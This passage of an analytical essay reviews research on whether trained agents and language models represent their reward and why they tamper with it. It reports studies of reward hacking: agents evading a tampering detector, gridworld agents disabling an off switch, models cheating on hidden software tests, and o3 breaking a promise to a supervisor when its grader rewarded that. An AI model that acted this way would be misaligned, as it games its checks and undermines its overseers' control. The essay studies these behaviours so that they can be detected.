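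In most of these theorems, the agent also receives an explicit description of its goal or of the change to its environment, and the analyst recovers the model by varying that description. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the description, so the agent has only its own history to rely on and must store whatever it knows about its environment in memory.

### Varying the reward process separately from the task

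A tester who controls the reward process can look for switching points in the original robot's own choices. Suppose a guard on the register blocks tampering with probability g. When it does, the register sticks one time in ten, as it does when the robot works. The tester tells the robot the value of g and changes nothing about the task. The expected rewards are then

tamper: 0.95(1 − g) + 0.1g = 0.95 − 0.85g

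work: 0.82

A robot that maximises reward and has an accurate model should switch from tampering to working when g passes about 0.15. The tester can then remove the guard and make the task easier. If the robot completes the task with probability d when it works, working earns 0.1 + 0.9d on average, and the robot should switch when d passes about 0.94. The guard tests the robot's knowledge of how tampering affects the register, and the easier task tests its knowledge of how the task affects the reward. A robot that tampered only out of habit would not switch in either test.

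The robot has to adjust without further training. If it switches after many unrewarded attempts, the tester has learned only that the robot can form a new habit, which does not require a causal model.

A robot that works at every value of g is harder to interpret. Richens and Everitt assume that the analyst knows the agent's utility function, but a learned agent's goals may be as uncertain as its beliefs. The robot might not know that tampering jams the register, or it might know and care about the task instead of the reward. If it accepts goals from the tester, the tester can ask it to bet on how often tampering would succeed. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, even mistaken ones, if its choices are close to optimal according to those beliefs. If the robot bets as though tampering succeeds 95 per cent of the time but still chooses to work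 when there is no guard, ignorance doesn't explain its choice.

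## How training can lose the distinction

The recovery theorems apply to agents that already do well on many tests, and training does not always produce such an agent. A learned agent can collect a lot of reward even if it doesn't distinguish observing a variable from setting it, or has no variable for its reward. The cause may be the data, what the learner stores, or the rule that updates it. Training also may not have required such a variable.

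### An agent that takes its own actions as evidence

Sequence models, which include language models, learn to predict the next item in a recorded sequence. A model trained on recordings of an expert can also act, by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. Ortega and colleagues use a game called prize-or-frog to explain what can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The recorded expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The training data include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

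Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box opened. When the expert reaches for a box, the model can correctly infer that θ = a. Now suppose the model has to play. It knows nothing about θ, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it gets

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

because in the recordings only θ = a is compatible with that choice. The model is certain of a prize whichever box it picks. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the choice carries no information about θ:

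P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a self-delusion. The ordinary Bayesian agent avoids it because its actions are inputs, but a sequence model predicts both actions and observations. The correct answer also depends on the causal graph. If opening a box determined where the prize was, a prize would be certain under the intervention too.

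The robot that treated its own choice to tamper as evidence that tampering works reasoned in the same way. A sequence model could learn this reasoning from recordings of technicians who tampered only when they knew it would work. If the model started with equal weights and then chose "tamper" itself, it would put the probability of a reward at 0.95 instead of 0.525.

Experience may fail to correct the delusion. In another of Ortega and colleagues' games, the best of five levers gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model conditions on its own actions, pulling a lever multiplies by six the odds that this lever is better than any given rival. Getting no reward divides those odds by only three, so an unrewarded pull still doubles them. In runs of 20 rounds, two of the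 three models that conditioned on their actions settled on a wrong lever. All three that treated their actions as interventions had mostly moved to the best lever by the end.

A tester can detect the problem by choosing the model's actions at random and comparing its predictions with the results. In prize-or-frog, the model would always predict a prize and be right half the time.

The remedy is to change the training so that the agent predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction, and continues from there. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done. The agent's penalty is −log P(expert's action), which is large if the agent gave that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. For observations they use ordinary "factual" teaching, which penalises poor predictions of what happened. Since the agent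 chose its past actions without knowing θ, those actions carry no information about θ, and the agent learns not to treat them as evidence.

However, this requires an expert who can respond during training. If only recordings are available, the agent may choose an action the expert did not take, and the recording can't show what would have followed from the agent's action. Another recording that begins with that action may come from a game with a different θ. More data of the same kind would not help. Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open.

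For a language model in conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to matter little if the observations reveal most of what the model needs to know. It can matter a great deal if the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

### A learner that stores only values

A model-free learner does not predict what its actions will do to the environment. Q-learning, a standard example, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it makes the update

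Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the learning rate. This resembles the Bayesian agent's recursion, but one experienced outcome replaces the sum over possible percepts. No environment hypothesis appears in it.

A robot that learns this way from single shifts ends up with only the two expected rewards, about 0.82 for working and 0.95 for tampering. It stores no value for the task or the register that it could change while leaving the rest alone.

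This becomes a problem when the reward process changes. Suppose the robot has tampered 100 times, received 95 rewards, and stored the average. An engineer then repairs the register so that tampering never works. A robot with a model could switch to working as soon as it learned of the repair. The model-free robot has to tamper 16 more times before its average falls below 0.82. Adding the repair to its description of the state wouldn't help at first, because the table would have no data for the new state.

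The stored value also combines what the designer wanted to communicate with any corruption of it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider tampering that adds some amount c to the feedback. If δ(s, a) is the true feedback and the agent cares only about the next step, standard reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

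E[c | s, a] + δ(s, a)

The learner sees only the sum. Current-RF optimisation avoids this by separating prediction from evaluation. In the version Uesato and colleagues describe, the agent fits one model of how the environment changes and another of the reward, then plans using only those models. Its simulated actions cannot alter the fitted reward model. The method still needs uncorrupted rewards in the data, since a model fitted to corrupted rewards would reproduce the corruption.

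A neural network trained by a model-free method could develop an internal model of its environment, even though the update rule doesn't require one. If the network adjusts slowly after a clearly announced change, that suggests it has not developed such a model or does not use it.

### How the learning rule treats an override

Two agents can train in the same environment, with the same rewards, and behave as if its causal graph were different. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study environments in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They compare four algorithms:

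- Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will execute the best available action at the next step.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action sampled from the agent's policy, even if a different action is executed.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed.
- An evolution strategy tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward, without modelling the steps in between.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values for an environment without overrides, even when all their training data come from an environment with overrides. The proof requires both algorithms to keep trying every action in every state, and Virtual Sarsa must also come to choose the action with the highest value. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, while the evolution strategy's objective accounts for all of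 them.

In their test environment, an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment sends it to the other place 10 per cent of the time. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, for a reward of −3. The resulting policies were the same in each of 100 training runs. Their average rewards follow from the rules:

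| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because it in effect optimises a causal influence diagram in which nobody can override the policy. It resembles the unaware agent, which plans as though its current policy will choose every later action. As a result, Q-learning keeps making a choice that the supervisor always blocks.

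The evolution strategy's policy consists of three choices, which training selected because together they earned the most reward. The agent behaves well only where the supervisor checks, which looks like deliberate deception, but the policy has no variable for the supervisor. If the supervisor began checking something else, the policy would not change until further training changed it. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from this behaviour that the agent represents an intervention on its reward signal.

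Ignoring overrides can be useful or harmful. Langlois and Everitt also trained the algorithms in two gridworlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

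A designer can get the desired behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If the learner receives the action it intended instead of the one it executed after drinking the whisky, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state and not on the rest of the policy.

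### Whether a policy needs a variable for reward

A policy trained by reinforcement may contain neither a model of reward nor a table of values. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will not usually come to care primarily about reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

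His argument starts with the training step, in which the algorithm responds to a reward by making certain actions more likely in similar situations. If a robot put rubbish in a bin because it saw the rubbish, training strengthens that response. It doesn't automatically create a thought about reward, just as it doesn't create a thought about blue walls because the robot was in a blue room. Reward-seeking is most likely to grow if the agent was already making decisions for the sake of reward.

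Training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents get a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. He also points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

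Some algorithms have convergence theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy under certain conditions. But those conditions include trying every action, and Turner argues that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He adds that an intelligent agent that already cared about putting rubbish away would have a reason not to press its reward button, because pressing it could change what the agent cared about.

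None of this contradicts the calculations for an ordinary Bayesian agent. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because AIXI maximises reward by definition. In a note added in 2023, he says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. He also acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not tried to analyse.

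Critics reply that the essay covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents and leaves out today's language models. They argue that these models do optimise reward, and that this is why they exploit flaws in their scoring. The critics are right that the essay leaves out language models, but I think pretraining is a more important difference than the algorithm, since developers still use policy-gradient methods on these models. A language model has read about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have the reward-related thoughts that training could strengthen.

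However, exploiting a flawed test doesn't prove that a model aims at reward, because the model may have learned a particular trick that used to work. Turner himself says that an agent can meet his definition of a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. So evidence about what an agent prefers is not enough to show that it has a variable for reward.

### Agents that push the blocks storing their reward

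Early experiments with neural-network agents used REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulator, which stores feedback in the positions of movable blocks. Uesato and colleagues' main task let an agent collect small apples worth 1 each and open a door to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

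In the proposed solution, decoupled approval, the agent learns from a supervisor's approval of individual actions. The supervisor already considers long-term consequences when giving approval, so the agent doesn't need to plan for future feedback. The agent also independently samples two actions from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other.

For example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent receives. An agent that always asks about the action it takes gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If it instead chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, picking each option half the time, it receives the bonus equally often for both questions. Asking about working then yields 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and asking about tampering yields 5. The difference stays at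 1 however large the bonus is, provided that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

The main results were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
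| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is probably close to the rate of accidental contact. Decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent when Q-learning was used instead of policy gradients. The approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek them out.

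The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode if its confidence exceeded 50 per cent. It worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent trained against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Reinforcement over a long training run is enough to explain this behavior, though it may look like planning. Movements that raised the reading without ending the episode became more common. These results show a rewarded habit but do not establish whether the agents represented the blocks' effect on their reward. One could test this by reversing the blocks' scale after training and letting the agent see how the new scale works. An agent that understood the mechanism should push the block the other way before it is rewarded for doing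 so.

### Language models that exploit their tests

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite that work when they warn that a reward-seeking model might ultimately try to seize control of the reward process.

Less drastic exploitation is already common. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. Some of the model's submissions were designed to reveal information about hidden tests. According to The Decoder's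 *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

A model that extracts information about a hidden test may have some idea of how the test affects the score, or it may have learned a general routine of looking for test files because doing so often raised its reward in training. The cheating rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. It would help to give the model the same task with a credible explanation that the visible tests no longer affect the score, and see whether it still seeks them out.

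Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how such behaviour develops by training coding models with an incomplete set of tests that had three exploitable flaws. They measured real success with a complete set. In the main experiment, the share of solutions passing the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

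At each stage of training, they also showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. The model could judge correctness from around step 27, predict acceptance from around step 47, and explain the flaws from around step 103. Sustained exploitation began only at around step 164. When the model considered solutions that exploited a flaw, it acknowledged that they were wrong 11 per cent of the time at step 40, rising to 74 per cent at step 200.

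This is evidence of more than a habit, because the model distinguishes a correct solution from one the tests will accept. In terms of the robot example, it has separate variables for the task D and the reward R, whereas the faulty model treats them as the same variable (R = D).

Beigi and colleagues then copied a model that was already exploiting the flaws and continued training it. When they repaired two flaws, 85 to 91 per cent of the remaining exploitation used the third. The model got better at explaining that flaw 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. When they based the reward on the complete tests, the share of solutions that exploited a flaw fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but the model could still identify the flaws when asked. They restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps.

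These changes are weaker evidence of a causal model than they appear. Nobody told the model about the repairs, and training continued throughout, so reinforcement could have strengthened whichever trick still worked. A better test would stop the training, tell the model which flaw had been repaired, and look at its next attempt. If it switched immediately to another flaw, it would be using knowledge of how the tests work.

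### Signs of reward inside the network

Researchers can also look for reward or grading in a network's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the three kinds of judgment from it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for acceptance by the tests and 0.85 for knowledge of the flaws. Removing the corresponding patterns reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. So the model's behaviour depends on these patterns. But removing them also reduced honest solutions that passed the flawed tests but only part of the complete set, so the patterns are not specific to cheating.

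*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used pairs of everyday sentences to find patterns for three concepts in models studied for reward hacking: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. For each concept, the patterns correctly classified all 20 pairs held back for testing. This shows that the models represent the concepts, but not that they use them to predict how an action will be scored.

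A different approach starts from expected success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer were enough to estimate whether a model would answer correctly. Switching off the most important 1 per cent in a single layer reduced one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers, while switching off random units had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues regard this causal evidence as preliminary.

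The "reward" in the experiment is the correctness of the answer, so the units could represent success at the task, the signal that indicates success, or both. Repeating the experiment with a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers could distinguish these possibilities. If the units tracked acceptance even when the answer was wrong, they would represent something closer to the reward signal.

Højmark and colleagues describe related findings from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour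 changed and its training reward fell. This experiment does not establish whether the model itself could represent an intervention on the grader, because the researchers were the ones intervening, and they intervened on the model's representation.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about reward. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies wrote code in the style they had been taught the grader preferred,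 the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

The contrast was necessary because a model told only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing, as models did in earlier trials. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

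They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. This time the documents concerned honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
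|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly did what the grader rewarded, against its developers' stated wishes. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

The method also distinguishes a narrow trick from a broader concern with reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to alter the files used to test their code. The invented documents didn't mention such tricks, and a model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change its coding style. But on one choice of coding style, Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.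 For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A model might have shown no shift because the grader doesn't influence its behavior, or because it failed to recall the documents when they were relevant.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that a trained model can represent how its actions affect its reward. Its behaviour changed when its belief about the grader changed, even though the task stayed the same. That is enough for the weakest reading of the original question, which is about predicting an action's consequences. The evidence doesn't show that the model can represent do(R = 1), because the grade still depended on the model's actions in every case.

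A natural extension would be to train one copy on documents saying that every answer in a certain environment receives full marks. This corresponds to setting the robot's switch variable to 1. A model that broke its promise only for the grade would no longer have a reason to break it, while a model acting from habit would probably continue.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes prompts for a quicker version of this test, for models whose training rewarded misbehaviour. In the original prompt, a user claims to grade the model's answers and to mark down cautious ones. One variant makes the same claim in different words, another changes the grader's name, and a third adds that the grader is off duty and the conversation will not be scored. If the misbehaviour is a habit tied to the original wording, it should weaken when the wording changes but persist when the grader is off duty. If the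 model misbehaves to earn a higher score, the misbehaviour should persist when the wording changes but weaken when the conversation will not be scored.

If a model keeps misbehaving after reading that nobody is scoring it, it may not have believed the message, and a tester would need to rule that out before calling the behaviour a habit. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting such claims in prompts because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise them as a test.
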